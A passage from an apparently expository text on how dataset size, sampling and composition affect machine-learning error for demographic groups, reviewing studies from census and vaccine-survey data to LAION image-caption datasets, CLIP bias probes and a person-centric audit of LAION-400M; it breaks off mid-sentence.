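Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, split each group's error into three parts, only one of which reliably shrinks as the dataset grows. That part is variance, the error that comes from which examples happen to be sampled. Two models of the same kind, trained on different random samples from one population, will make different predictions for some people. These differences will usually be more common among members of a group with few examples.

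Another part comes from the form of the model. Suppose income rises steadily with age in one group but peaks at 45 in another. A model limited to straight lines will fit the first group well and the second badly, even with a billion examples. Chen and colleagues use the statistical term "bias" for this part, but "model-form error" is a safer name here because the error comes from the model rather than the dataset.

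The rest is noise, the errors that even the best possible model would make with the recorded features. If two patients have identical records and only one dies, no model can get both right. Noise is higher for a group when the features are less predictive of its members' outcomes, and the remedy is to record additional features for each person.

group error = noise + model-form error + variance

The gap between two groups is the sum of their differences in these three parts. (For right-or-wrong predictions, variance counts as negative wherever the typical model is wrong, because a model that disagrees with it is right.) If the groups differ in noise, closing the gap requires either new information or worse predictions than the model could make for at least one group.

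Chen and colleagues trained models on US census records of 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The main model missed 44.8% of high-earning women and 38.8% of high-earning men. Increasing the training set from 1,000 to 10,000 people had shrunk this gap by 40%, but the fitted curves suggest that it would level off at about 4 percentage points with unlimited data. The model also mistook 11.1% of low-earning men for high earners, compared with 3.3% of low-earning women. The projected gap with unlimited data was about the same, at 8 points, so more records of the same kind would not have narrowed it.

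Missing information may explain part of the remaining gap. Among executives and managers, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women but only 15.7% of high-earning men, while in other occupations the rates were much closer. The recorded features may explain managers' pay better for men than for women, in which case finer job categories would help more than data on more people. Models that predicted book ratings from the text of reviews also did worse on books by women, but there the results suggested that sampling more reviews for the less represented gender might remove the gap completely.

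A team can run the same check on its own data by training on a tenth, a quarter, half and all of the examples, then plotting each group's error on the same held-out test set. If a group's curve is still falling steeply at full size, collecting more data is worthwhile. If the curve is flat, the money should probably go to a more flexible model or better features. How far a curve will eventually fall is harder to tell, because at practical sizes most of the error tends to be the part that shrinks with more data. The check also won't catch bad labels, which Chen and colleagues set aside, so the health-cost algorithm would probably have passed it.

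### When the sample is not random

Learning curves are only a good guide if the new examples come from the same population as the test set. Data from the web, or from people who volunteer it, often doesn't. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, derived an exact formula for how far the average of such a sample lies from the population's average:

error = ρ × √((1 − f) / f) × σ

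Here f is the fraction of the population that the dataset records, and σ is the standard deviation of the quantity measured, or how much it varies from person to person. ρ is the correlation, across the population, between whether the dataset includes a person and that person's value of the quantity. In a random sample, ρ is close to zero. If vaccinated people are more likely to answer a survey about vaccines, ρ is positive and the survey overestimates the vaccination rate. The formula follows from algebra alone, so it assumes only that the recorded values are true.

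Suppose half of a country's 250 million adults are vaccinated and 250,000 adults answer a survey. Then f, the fraction who answer, is 0.001, √((1 − f)/f) is about 31.6, and σ, the standard deviation of vaccination status, is 0.5. A correlation of 0.01 between being vaccinated and answering gives an error of 0.01 × 31.6 × 0.5 = 0.158, or nearly 16 percentage points, about the typical error of a random sample of ten people. Now suppose the 250,000 people live in a city of 312,500 adults, with the same vaccination rate and correlation. Then f is 0.8, and the error is a quarter of a percentage point. A dataset's size therefore means little without the size of the population it is drawn from.

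*Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys from 2021 with official counts of first doses. A survey of Facebook users collected about 250,000 responses a week, and its estimate in May was 17 percentage points too high. In April, a week of its responses estimated national uptake about as accurately as a random sample of fewer than ten people would have. The Census Bureau's survey, with about 75,000 responses a round, was 14 points too high in May. The third survey used a panel of about 1,000 people, run by the polling company Ipsos with the news site Axios, and the official figure fell within its margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds. Ipsos had recruited the panel from a list of postal addresses and gave tablets and internet access to members who had none at home.

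The large surveys were still inaccurate after weighting. The Facebook survey adjusted for age and gender but not for education, and its weighted results under-represented people without a degree by nearly 20 percentage points. The Census Bureau adjusted for education and ethnicity, but its estimate was still more than ten percentage points too high in late May.

The designers of the Facebook survey objected, in *Big data, big problems* (2021), that no single number sums up a survey's suitability for every purpose. They put their survey's effective sample size at thousands or tens of thousands of responses a week for deciding which places need resources. They are right that quality depends on purpose, and Meng defines it that way too, but the survey's comparisons between places could also be unreliable. Bradley and colleagues found that its ranking of states by uptake agreed poorly with the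 official ranking in March 2021 (a rank correlation of 0.31), though much better in May (0.78).

Small surveys can also be inaccurate. *Exploring the big data paradox for various estimands using vaccination data* (2023) found that in India, the 25,000 responses in a typical week of the large survey were about as accurate as a random sample of two people. A smaller survey with about 2,700 responses was about as accurate as a random sample of nine. *Evaluating the accuracy of survey data* compared 34 German surveys with vaccination records for people aged 18 to 59 and found a median error of 9.8 percentage points.

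Meng's formula is about averages, and Meng treats predictions about individuals as a harder problem. But much of what a model learns is averages, such as how often members of a group repay loans or how often a word appears near the group's name. The formula applies to each of these averages within a group, using the group's own population and correlation. A million web pages about a small ethnic minority can badly misrepresent it if most are crime reports, and adding another million collected the same way would not correct this.

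### A scaling law for groups

Even when each group's examples are a fair sample of that group, someone has to decide how many to collect from each. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a formula that predicts a group's error from two counts:

error = s·n_g^(−p) + t·n^(−q) + d

Here n_g is the number of examples from the group, and n is the total from all groups. The other letters are constants that a team estimates by training on subsets of different sizes and group shares. Two terms shrink as data is added because a model learns some things from everyone's examples and others only from the group's own. For example, if pay rises with experience at the same rate in two groups but starts at different levels, everyone's records help to estimate the rate, while only a group's own records help to estimate its starting level. The constant d is the error that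 remains however large n_g and n become, which comes from noise and from a model form that doesn't match the true relationship.

For a worked example, take s = t = 1, p = q = 0.5 and d = 0.05 for both groups, with a dataset of 10,000 people in which the smaller group's share is 5%. The smaller group's error is 1/√500 + 1/√10,000 + 0.05, or about 0.105, and the majority's is about 0.070. Other datasets give these errors:

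| Dataset | Smaller group's examples | Majority's examples | Smaller group's error | Majority's error | Smaller group's error if its d is 0.15 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Starting point | 500 | 9,500 | 10.5% | 7.0% | 20.5% |
| Ten times as many of both | 5,000 | 95,000 | 6.7% | 5.6% | 16.7% |
| 4,500 more from the smaller group only | 5,000 | 9,500 | 7.2% | 6.9% | 17.2% |
| Equal shares of 10,000 | 5,000 | 5,000 | 7.4% | 7.4% | 17.4% |
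| A billion at the original shares | 50 million | 950 million | 5.0% | 5.0% | 15.0% |

Growing the dataset tenfold requires 90,000 new people and cuts the gap in error between the groups from about 3.5 percentage points to 1.1. Adding just 4,500 people, all from the smaller group, lowers that group's error almost as much and cuts the gap to less than half a point. The majority's error also falls slightly, because the formula for error includes a term for the total size of the dataset.

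The last column shows the most worrying case. If the smaller group's error floor is 0.15, perhaps because the recorded features describe its members poorly, its error can't fall below 15% however many people the team recruits. The majority's error is already 7%. Even with a billion examples, the gap is still 10 points, and unless the team lowers the floor, it can equalize the error rates only by making the majority's predictions worse.

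Returns diminish quickly even in the favourable case. If the team starts with 10,000 people and adds only members of the smaller group, it needs about 1,800 of them to bring the group's error down to 8%, about 6,300 to reach 7%, and about 35,000 to reach 6%, but it can never quite reach 5%.

### The best share for a small group

A team with a fixed budget might expect population shares to give the lowest overall error. Rolf and colleagues show that they generally don't. If the exponent p is the same for every group, overall error is lowest when each group's share of the dataset is proportional to

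(population share × s)^(1/(p+1))

In the worked example, this gives the 5% group 12.3% of the dataset. An additional example helps a group more when the group has few, and until the group reaches 12.3%, that benefit outweighs its small weight in the average. If p is 1 and s is equal across groups, the formula gives the square-root shares that Hadfield and Konya propose for planning surveys. As p approaches 0, the best shares approach the groups' shares of the population.

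Raising the smaller group's share from 5% to 12.3% lowers the overall error only slightly, from 7.20% to 7.16%, but it lowers the smaller group's error from 10.5% to 8.8%. Equal shares would remove the gap between the groups and raise the overall error only to 7.4%. Rolf and colleagues saw a similar pattern when they varied the shares of two groups in five real datasets. Over a wide middle range of shares, the overall error hardly changed, while the errors of the separate groups could change considerably. In a collection of skin photographs, for example, overall performance dropped markedly only when patients aged 55 and over made up less than a fifth of the training set. A developer who says that more balanced data would reduce accuracy too much should therefore have to show how accuracy changes with the groups' shares.

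### Where the power law fits poorly

The exponents in the worked example are optimistic for many kinds of data. Rolf and colleagues estimated p at about 0.5 for photographs of animals and vehicles, but at 0.13 and 0.20 for the two age groups in the skin photographs. For book reviews, online courses and incomes, p was between 0.02 and 0.21. Total size had more influence in these three datasets, so collecting extra data from one group would have achieved less. Ten times as many examples from a group remove 68% of the group's own term if p is 0.5, but only 21% if p is 0.1. The exponents also differed between groups, which makes the formula for the best shares only approximate.

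Estimates from a small pilot are unstable. Rolf and colleagues drew 2,500 book reviews from each of two genres, fitted the scaling law, and used it to choose the genre shares in a larger dataset that should minimise error on whichever genre the model handled worse. Over ten trials, this did better on average than population shares or equal shares, without raising the overall error. But for a dataset of 40,000, the recommended share of one genre ranged from almost zero to 82%, depending on which reviews were in the pilot. For a dataset of 5,000, it ranged from almost zero to 4%. A pilot is therefore a reasonable guide for the next doubling of the data, but a poor one for a dataset eight times the pilot's size.

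Some groups gain nothing from a larger share of the data. *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?* (2025) varied groups' shares in the data used to fine-tune models, or train them further after their initial training. For men and women in one medical dataset, the shares made no difference to performance, so there was no downward curve to fit the law to reliably.

*Guiding Data Allocation for Robust Subpopulation Generalization* (2026) presents a newer method that calculates which groups' examples to add next without fitting a curve. On a synthetic version of a bird-classification benchmark, it beat an allocation method based on scaling laws on both average accuracy and accuracy for the worst-served group. The scaling-law method also needed five training runs each time it chose a direction. The newer method's target group sizes were not always equal, which is further evidence against treating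 an even split as the ideal.

### Why a new source can hurt a group

Under the scaling law, extra data from anyone either helps or has no effect. Rolf and colleagues found an exception in the skin photographs, which came from several medical studies. The largest study supplied 7,401 of the 16,965 training images, and all of its lesions were benign. They tested models on images from the other studies, measuring how often a model ranked a malignant lesion above a benign one. This rate was 0.890 when they trained on all the images and 0.905 when they left out the largest study.

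Shen, Raji and Chen (2024) explain in *The Data Addition Dilemma* that adding a new source makes the dataset larger, which reduces variance, but can also make the training data less like the people on whom the model will be used. Suppose a hospital has 1,000 intensive-care records with a death rate of 10%, and it adds 3,000 from a hospital with a death rate of 2%. The death rate in the combined records is 4%. Unless the recorded features explain the difference between the hospitals, a model trained on these records will underestimate the risk of death for the first hospital's patients. This can also happen to only one group of patients, if that group differs more between the two hospitals than other patients do.

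Shen and colleagues trained models to predict deaths in intensive care at 12 American hospitals. They measured performance by the AUC, the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a patient who died than to one who survived. Adding data from one hospital raised the AUC by 0.08 at a second hospital and lowered it by 0.01 at a third.

The researchers then looked for a way to choose data sources in advance. Differences between hospitals in age, sex, race and death rates did not significantly predict how badly a model trained at one would perform at another. Training a simple classifier to tell two hospitals' records apart was a better guide, because the classifier does worse when the records are more alike. At one hospital, a model trained only on the hospital's own data had an AUC of 0.842. Adding data from the three most similar hospitals raised it to 0.855, and adding data from the three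 least similar lowered it to 0.826.

Adding training data from similar hospitals did not reliably improve accuracy for the worst-served group. At one hospital, that group's accuracy rose from 58% to 83% after data from the three most similar hospitals was added, but at another it fell from 75% to 50%. Shen and colleagues suspect that small samples caused the drop. The second hospital's patients were 96% White, and a test set of 400 would include only about seven Black patients, so a single prediction would change accuracy for Black patients by 14 points.

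A later study by two of the same researchers makes the problem look harder. Tan, Shen and Chen (2026), in *Investigating Data Interventions for Subgroup Fairness*, used the same 12 hospitals and tracked each ethnic group separately. At one hospital, adding any other hospital's data improved accuracy overall and for White and Black patients, but almost always reduced it for patients recorded as "Other". Adding sources that raised a group's share of the training data, or that had more of its members, did not reliably help that group. The similarity score from the earlier study had no significant correlation with the change in accuracy for White or Black patients.

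Accuracy for a minority group tended to rise when adding a new source brought the model's predicted outcome rate for that group closer to the true rate. This link is partly arithmetic, because a model that predicts death for 5% of a group when 15% die must be wrong about at least 10% of the group. A team can calculate the predicted rate only after training a model with the new source, so they can't use it to decide which hospital to ask for data.

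Tan and colleagues also tried recalibrating the models, or adjusting the predicted probabilities after training to match how often the outcome occurs. They recommend combining recalibration with careful choice of sources, but their results for minority groups are mixed. With the best available source, recalibration increased the average gain for "Other" patients from 6.1 to 8.7 points but reduced it for Black patients from 4.2 to 3.4. With the worst source, it increased the average loss for "Other" patients from 3.4 to 13.0 points. They used only 200 patients for each recalibration, few of whom can have come from the smaller groups.

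All of this evidence comes from intensive care data and skin images, and the problems may be smaller with other kinds of data. But no published rule yet predicts from a source's demographics whether adding it will help a particular group. A team considering a new source should train the model with and without it and compare the errors for every group, using a test set with enough members of each group to tell a real change from chance.

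## What happened to bias as web datasets grew

A web-scale dataset contains hundreds of millions of items or more, gathered automatically by software. These datasets have grown so fast that researchers can compare an early version with a later one several times its size. They have done this most often with the captioned images collected by LAION, a German non-profit. LAION-400M, released in 2021, has about 400 million images with English captions. LAION-2B, the English part of a 2022 release, has just over 2 billion. Both come from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and most captions are alt text, the descriptions that websites attach to images for people who can't see them.

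The open-source project OpenCLIP has published models of the same design trained on each dataset, so outsiders can compare the models as well as the data.

### How a CLIP-type model labels a face

CLIP is a type of model that OpenAI introduced in 2021. One half turns an image into a list of numbers, and the other half does the same for text. Training adjusts both halves on large batches of captioned images, so that each image's list becomes more similar to its own caption's list and less similar to those of the other captions in the batch. The model learns what a nurse or a criminal looks like only from the pictures that appear with those words.

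To probe the model, a researcher gives it a photograph and several candidate captions, such as "a photo of a criminal" and "a photo of a human being". The model gives each caption a similarity score s, and a formula turns the scores into probabilities:

probability of caption i = exp(100 × sᵢ) / Σ exp(100 × sⱼ)

Multiplying the scores by 100 makes small differences between them matter a lot. If a face scores 0.25 for "criminal", 0.24 for "human being" and 0.20 for each of six other captions, the probability of "criminal" is 71%. Raising only the "human being" score to 0.26 reduces the probability of "criminal" to 27%. The probabilities always add up to 100%, so the model has to choose a caption even if none fits.

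### Hateful captions in the two datasets

For *Into the LAION's Den* (2023), Birhane, Prabhu and colleagues sampled 100,000 captions from each of the datasets' files, for a total of 3.2 million from LAION-400M and 12.8 million from LAION-2B. They used a program called pysentimiento to estimate the probability that each caption was hateful, aimed at particular people, or aggressive. Their "hate content rate" is the percentage of captions whose probability exceeds a cut-off, usually 50%.

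At that cut-off, the rate rose from 0.298% to 0.344%, a relative increase of about 15%. The researchers report a more cautious increase of nearly 12%, measured from the top of the margin of error for the smaller dataset (0.304%) to the bottom of the margin for the larger one (0.341%). The rate was higher in LAION-2B at every cut-off they used.

The difference is fewer than five extra captions in every 10,000. But LAION-2B is also more than five times as large, so the estimated number of such captions rose from about 1.2 million to about 8 million. Nearly all of that increase would have happened even if the rate had stayed the same.

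The rate's reliability depends on pysentimiento's accuracy. It scored one caption, a political headline about government spending on illegal immigrants, as 90% likely to be hateful. Many readers would call the headline hostile, but some would not call it hate speech. Such mistakes matter less when comparing two datasets, provided they are equally common in both. A bigger limitation is that the rate describes captions and doesn't show whether a model trained on them would treat people worse.

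### "Criminal" labels in 14 models

In *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024) therefore tested 14 OpenCLIP models on 597 portraits from the Chicago Face Dataset. The people pictured were paid volunteers who chose their own race and gender from a fixed list. They all wear the same grey T-shirt and have a neutral expression, so clothing and mood are unlikely to explain differences between groups. Each model assigned each portrait one of eight labels: human being, animal, gorilla, chimpanzee, orangutan, thief, criminal or suspicious person. All but "human being" came from OpenAI's test of CLIP.

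The effect of moving from LAION-400M to LAION-2B depended on model size. In the larger design, with about 428 million parameters, the probability assigned to the label "criminal" rose by 65% for Black men and 69% for Latino men. In the smaller designs, with about 150 million, it fell by 20% for Black men and 47% for Latino men. Averaged over all the portraits, the probability rose by 37.5% in the larger design and fell by 33% in the smaller ones.

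The researchers also report that labels naming animals became rarer as the dataset grew, but this is only limited reassurance because those labels had probabilities close to zero with both datasets.

The finding about large models rests on very few training runs. Only four of the 14 models learned from LAION-2B, and many of the others are pairs of snapshots from the same training run, taken one pass through the data apart. Three designs were trained on both versions of the dataset, and only one of those is large. If OpenCLIP had retrained that design from a different random starting point, the size of the increase, and perhaps its direction, might have changed.

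Forcing the model to choose one of eight captions is also a problem. The large model labelled 77% of Black faces and 71% of Latino faces "criminal", but also 61% of White faces and 28% of Asian ones. Since it gave that label even to most White people in grey T-shirts, the captions probably suit the pictures badly and small differences in similarity decide the result. The gaps between groups are still worrying, because the portraits are so alike in other ways. Birhane and colleagues acknowledge that changing the labels, the wording of the captions or the model design could easily reverse the results, but argue that they followed standard choices throughout and still found harm. Their findings are a good reason not to assume that a larger dataset is safer, but they don't establish that larger datasets make large models more biased.

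### Separating size from source

*Data Matters Most* (Al Sahili, Patras and Purver, 2025) tried to separate the effects of model size, data size and data source. It compared small and large versions of OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from 400 million private image-text pairs, with small and large OpenCLIP models trained on the two LAION datasets. It also used far more pictures: 10,954 portraits balanced by ethnicity and gender, and 4,934 photographs of people in settings such as offices.

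Their measure, skew, is the relative gap in how often two groups receive a label. If a model labels 12% of one group and 8% of another as criminals, the skew is (12 − 8) / 8 = 0.5. For ethnicity they averaged the skew over all pairs of groups. These are the results for the crime captions in the OpenCLIP models:

| Model and pictures | Gender skew, 400M | Gender skew, 2B | Racial skew, 400M | Racial skew, 2B |
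|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Small, portraits | 0.45 | 1.07 | 1.64 | 1.30 |
| Small, people in settings | 1.86 | 1.98 | 0.69 | 1.34 |
| Large, portraits | 2.18 | 2.65 | 2.76 | 4.02 |
| Large, people in settings | 3.10 | 1.24 | 2.18 | 4.64 |

With the larger dataset, gender skew rose in three of the four rows, and so did racial skew. Al Sahili and colleagues write that every measure of bias got worse, but their own figures contradict this. For captions about friendliness and assertiveness, skew rose in only eight of 16 comparisons. The share of portraits labeled as criminals stayed the same or fell slightly in all four rows, and in the large design it was 3% with either dataset. Skew can be high even when a label is rare, since rates of 0.5% and 2% give a skew of 3.

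The 3% result also shows why a single probe can mislead. In the Chicago test, the same large model design labeled most Black, Latino and White people as criminals. The two tests used different photographs and candidate captions, and they give very different estimates of how often the model does this.

The paper is inconsistent about the effect of data source. According to its abstract, replacing OpenAI's private data with LAION-400M lowered gender skew and raised racial skew. But in the paper's table, for the crime captions, gender skew rose in three of four comparisons and racial skew fell in three of four. In the large model tested on portraits, for example, gender skew rose from 0.23 to 2.18 and racial skew fell from 5.28 to 2.76. The table does support the paper's title, since changing the source moved these skews by about 1.6 on average, up or down, compared with about 1.0 for the fivefold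 increase in size.

### What else changed between the two datasets

LAION-2B was filtered less strictly than LAION-400M. To build both datasets, LAION used one of OpenAI's CLIP models to score how well each caption matched its image, then dropped pairs that scored below a minimum. For LAION-400M the minimum was 0.3, a choice the collectors described as conservative. For LAION-2B they lowered it to 0.28. LAION-2B therefore includes pairs that the earlier filter would have rejected, and the extra hateful captions may be concentrated among them. Birhane and colleagues raise this possibility, and also suspect that the larger collection drew more heavily on poor-quality parts of Common Crawl.

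Judging by the names of the published models, the large design was also trained on more examples from LAION-2B (32 billion) than from LAION-400M (about 13 billion, from 32 passes through the dataset). The longer training could explain a change in its behaviour.

Training a third model on 400 million pairs picked at random from LAION-2B, for the same number of steps as the others, could separate these effects. Comparing it with the LAION-400M model would show the effect of the new filter and sources, and comparing it with the full LAION-2B model would show the effect of size. A company replacing an old web dataset with a bigger one can run the same comparisons on a small scale.

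### Why size might not bring diversity

The original argument for larger datasets was that correct examples would outweigh the errors. One wrong caption on a photograph of a dog hardly matters if a million other dog photographs have correct captions. Some developers concluded that they could skip most of the expensive work of checking and labelling. But averaging doesn't remove errors that skew the same way, as the huge but inaccurate vaccine surveys showed.

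In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), a paper about language models, Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that size does not guarantee diversity, because people with poor internet access write little of the web and people who are harassed online are less likely to stay and contribute. Collecting more pages then mostly adds more from people who were already well represented. Diaz and Madaio argue in *Scaling Laws Do Not Scale* that as a dataset grows, it takes in more communities, whose ideas of a good answer may conflict, so a model's overall score can improve while some of those communities find it worse.

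Under either argument, a larger dataset could still help small groups, because they gain examples even if their share stays the same. The LAION comparison is too messy to show how much the extra examples help.

### From one billion pairs to 100 billion

The best-controlled experiment, and the strongest evidence in favour of scale, comes from Google DeepMind. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025) gathered 100 billion image-text pairs and removed only harmful images and personal information. They then drew random subsets of one billion and ten billion pairs. Each model was trained on 100 billion examples in total, with the smallest dataset repeated about 100 times, so only the number of different examples varied.

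Increasing the dataset from ten billion to 100 billion pairs made no significant difference on standard tests, which mostly use Western pictures, but it did improve results on tests of cultural diversity. A mid-sized model correctly identified where photographs of household items came from 35.9% of the time with ten billion pairs and 41.7% with 100 billion. Performance also improved more in rare languages such as Telugu than in common ones. The gains were much smaller when the model had to recognise an object instead of its origin. The largest model's error rate on household items from around the world fell only from 48.6% to 47.4%.

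Gender stereotypes did not change. Wang and colleagues had the models label random pictures from a standard collection of everyday images as either "male" or "female". The models chose "male" between 83% and 88% of the time, whatever the size of the training dataset. More data also did not weaken the association between men or women and particular jobs, such as "manager" or "secretary".

The researchers also conclude that more data narrowed the gaps in accuracy between regions and between income levels, but only the regional result is convincing. As the dataset grew from ten billion to 100 billion pairs, the regional gap shrank in all three model sizes, from 4.0 to 2.8 points in the mid-sized one. The gap between richer and poorer households stayed at around 30 points, falling by 0.9 points in two of the models and rising by 0.6 in the third.

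These results make sense because the smaller datasets were random samples of the largest. Telugu pages supplied 0.036% of the pairs, so the number of Telugu pairs grew from about 360,000 in the dataset of a billion to 36 million in the dataset of 100 billion. But random sampling keeps proportions roughly the same, so any link between men and management was about as strong in all three datasets.

The researchers also improved results for seven rare languages considerably by raising each to 1% of the training examples. Results for common languages fell only slightly.

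### Comparing many models at once

Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance*, tested 131 published CLIP-type models for associations between groups of people and pleasant or unpleasant words and pictures. The family of datasets a model was trained on predicted the strength of its associations, but the number of pairs in the dataset and the model's size and design did not. An earlier comparison of nine models had suggested that larger datasets go with less bias. However, the newer estimate for dataset size is weaker than a sample of 131 models suggests, because it depends on the few dataset families that come in several sizes.

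Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026), in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*, found a more favourable result for larger datasets when they tested whether 194 models relied on shortcuts. In one test, models had to judge whether a celebrity had blond hair, which is hard for a model that treats blondness as a female trait. The score was the accuracy for the group with the most errors, usually blond men. Models trained on larger datasets tended to score higher, with a rank correlation of 0.57. On a harder test, with cars pasted onto misleading backgrounds, the correlation was 0.41. Larger models also did better on the hair test, but model size made no difference on the car test.

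Growth in LAION contributed little to the overall correlation. Models trained on LAION-400M averaged 79.0% on the hair test and 60.3% on the car test, while those trained on LAION-2B averaged 76.0% and 62.2%. Much of the correlation may come from datasets that were too small. In a series of unfiltered datasets, the average score on the hair test rose from 44.4% with 13 million pairs to 82.1% with 12.8 billion. Sarridis and colleagues didn't train these models themselves, so the models trained on larger datasets often differed in design as well.

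The two surveys measured different things, so they disagree less than their conclusions suggest. A model trained on more examples of blond men can become better at recognising them and still associate one ethnic group with unpleasant words.

### Language models

Something similar seems to happen in text-only models. In *Explicit vs. Implicit*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested for bias in two ways. In the indirect test, a model received a shuffled list of names, half typical of White people and half of Black people, and chose names to fill the blanks in a sentence that linked one name with a good word and the other with a bad one. In the direct test, it rated how much it agreed with a similar sentence that named the groups.

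In Meta's Llama models, bias on the direct test fell as the training data and the models grew, while bias on the indirect test rose. Alignment training, which teaches a model after its main training to behave as its developers want, greatly reduced bias on the direct test but barely affected bias on the indirect one. Newer Llama models were trained on different text as well as more of it, so size may not be the only cause. The gap between the tests also appears in other models. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) cites earlier research in which many models designed to avoid open bias still reliably showed bias on indirect tests adapted from psychology.

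A developer who tests a new model only with direct questions about different groups could therefore conclude that more data had removed a bias when it had only disappeared from the answers to those questions. The tests should also include tasks that never mention the group, such as ranking CVs that are identical except for the name.

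## Auditing the composition of a web-scale dataset

Much of the evidence about web-scale datasets comes from testing models and inferring what the data must contain. In a dataset audit, an auditor examines the contents directly, either before training or independently of it. Web-scale datasets are too large to label by hand. LAION-400M contains about 200 million human figures large enough to classify, and labelling them at five seconds each would take about 280,000 hours, or 140 years of full-time work. Auditors therefore have to use software for nearly all of the examination, and much of their effort goes into checking that software.

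*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) audited images of people across the whole dataset. LAION distributes links to images, not the images themselves, and links stop working, so the audit used a September 2022 copy with 375.7 million captioned images, about 91% of the original.

### Sampling or scanning everything

A random sample is enough to estimate how often anything common appears in a dataset. If 35% of 10,000 people chosen at random from the dataset are women, the true share is very probably between 34% and 36%, whether the dataset contains a million people or a billion.

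Rare content is harder to measure from a random sample. If a sample of n items contains no examples of something, its frequency in the full dataset could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. An auditor who reads 10,000 random captions out of 400 million without finding a particular slur can only conclude that the dataset probably has fewer than 120,000 captions containing it. Combinations of attributes can also be too rare to show up in a sample. Suppose one caption in 20,000 mentions a plumber, and one in 20 of those pictures shows a woman. The full dataset would have about 1,000 pictures of women captioned as plumbers, but a sample of 10,000 would most likely have none.

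Girrbach and colleagues needed a full scan because they wanted to compare men and women for each of thousands of words. They still used samples to choose their settings and check their labels.

### Finding people and labelling them

They started with YOLO11, a program that draws a box around each object it recognises, and kept every box that it rated at least 25% likely to contain a person. This low threshold lets in more false boxes but misses fewer people, and later steps can discard the false ones. This produced 276.8 million boxes. A person checked 200 images and found that the boxes were entirely correct in 82.5% of them. Another 10% had a box around something that wasn't a person, and 7.5% had at least one person without a box.

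A detector that misses one group more often than another would skew every later count. Face detectors, for example, can miss people with darker skin more often. On two collections of photographs in which humans had verified the boxes around people, YOLO11 found 98% and 95% of the people. It did slightly better on men and White people in one collection and on women and darker-skinned people in the other, so there was no consistent bias.

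Many boxes were too small to classify. The researchers shrank 1,286 labelled photographs step by step and found that a model still matched the human gender labels at least 90% of the time down to 30 pixels on the shorter side. Dropping smaller boxes left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million images. This removed more than a quarter of the detected people, so any group that appears mostly in crowds or backgrounds would be under-counted.

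For gender, the researchers took 3 million boxes and asked three vision-language models whether each showed only men, only women, both, or nobody whose gender was clear. They shuffled the order of the answer options because models can favour a particular letter. They then picked 100,000 of these boxes, nearly all of which had the same label from all three models, and used them to train a smaller classifier to label the whole dataset.

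The researchers added a step for ethnicity. For each of seven categories (Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White), they searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, took a million boxes from the matching images, and kept a box only if all three models assigned it to that category. The final training and test sets drew on 25,000 boxes per category, plus 25,000 that all three models labelled unclear.

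Using agreement among models to label pictures costs less than human labelling, and models with different training are less likely to make the same mistake. But it favours pictures that are easy to classify. The gender classifier was right on 97% of its test set, but that set came from the same pool of boxes on which the three original models had agreed, and they had disagreed on more than a quarter of the 3 million boxes. The ethnicity classifier scored 87% on an even more selective test set. All three models agreed with the caption on 33.5% of the candidates for "Black" and only 2.7% of those for "Latino". The classifier still did better on Latino faces than on East Asian or Southeast Asian ones, perhaps because the few Latino pictures selected were the most stereotypical.

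### Checking the labels against people

A fairer check uses pictures that nobody selected for being easy. Two people labelled 648 images, which the researchers had chosen to cover every predicted gender and ethnicity, and the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa. Kappa corrects for the agreement that two labellers would reach by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

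Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, where 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Suppose two people each label 90% of a set of photographs White, and their labels agree on 88% of the photographs. If they assigned labels at random in the same proportions, they would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% on average. Kappa is therefore (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.33, which is poor despite the high raw agreement.

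On ethnicity, the classifier agreed with the two people, on average, almost as closely as they agreed with each other. Kappa averaged 0.638 between the classifier and a person, and was 0.654 between the two people. If the eight labels (including "unclear") had been equally common, these figures would mean agreement on about 68% and 70% of the images. This doesn't show that the classifier's labels were correct, because the people were guessing too. They often disagreed about who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern, and about who was East Asian or Southeast Asian.

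Gender was easier to label. In this check, neither the classifier nor the human labellers confused men with women, but when a person was mostly hidden, the classifier sometimes chose a gender from clothing where the humans chose "unclear".

Labels like these can support statements about how large numbers of people look to others, such as "captions about crime appear more often with people who look Middle Eastern", but they can't establish how anyone identifies, and they leave out non-binary people. A difference between Black and White people should remain despite labelling errors, while a small difference between East Asian and Southeast Asian people might come entirely from confusion between the two labels. Girrbach and colleagues release the gender and ethnicity labels only on request and prohibit their use for surveillance or profiling.

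### Who is in LAION-400M

About 42% of the labelled boxes show men and 35% show women. Without the unclear and mixed boxes, men make up about 55%. Only 17% of the images with people show both men and women. A caption usually describes the whole image, so in most of the other images with people, its words can become associated with one gender.

White people account for about 28% of the boxes, four times as many as the next largest group, Black people. But ethnicity is unclear in more than half of the boxes, so these shares can't be compared directly with a reference population. In the test set, the classifier labeled White people "unclear" more often than others, which suggests that their real share is higher. A separate check gave weak evidence that it might do the same with Black people.

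The captions give a rough idea of geography. Among images that show a person and have a caption naming a country, the United States comes first with about 603,000 and India second with 602,000. Countries in Africa, South America and Southeast Asia have few images relative to their populations. China would rank first by captions alone, but under a quarter of the images whose captions mention it show a person.

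The researchers repeated the count on CC12M, another web collection, which has 12 million captioned images. The group shares were similar, with somewhat more White people, so the imbalance is not unique to LAION.

### Two formulas for association

Group shares can't reveal whether a group keeps appearing with certain words. For this, Girrbach and colleagues picked out the images whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared the groups in them with the groups in the whole dataset. The relative change is

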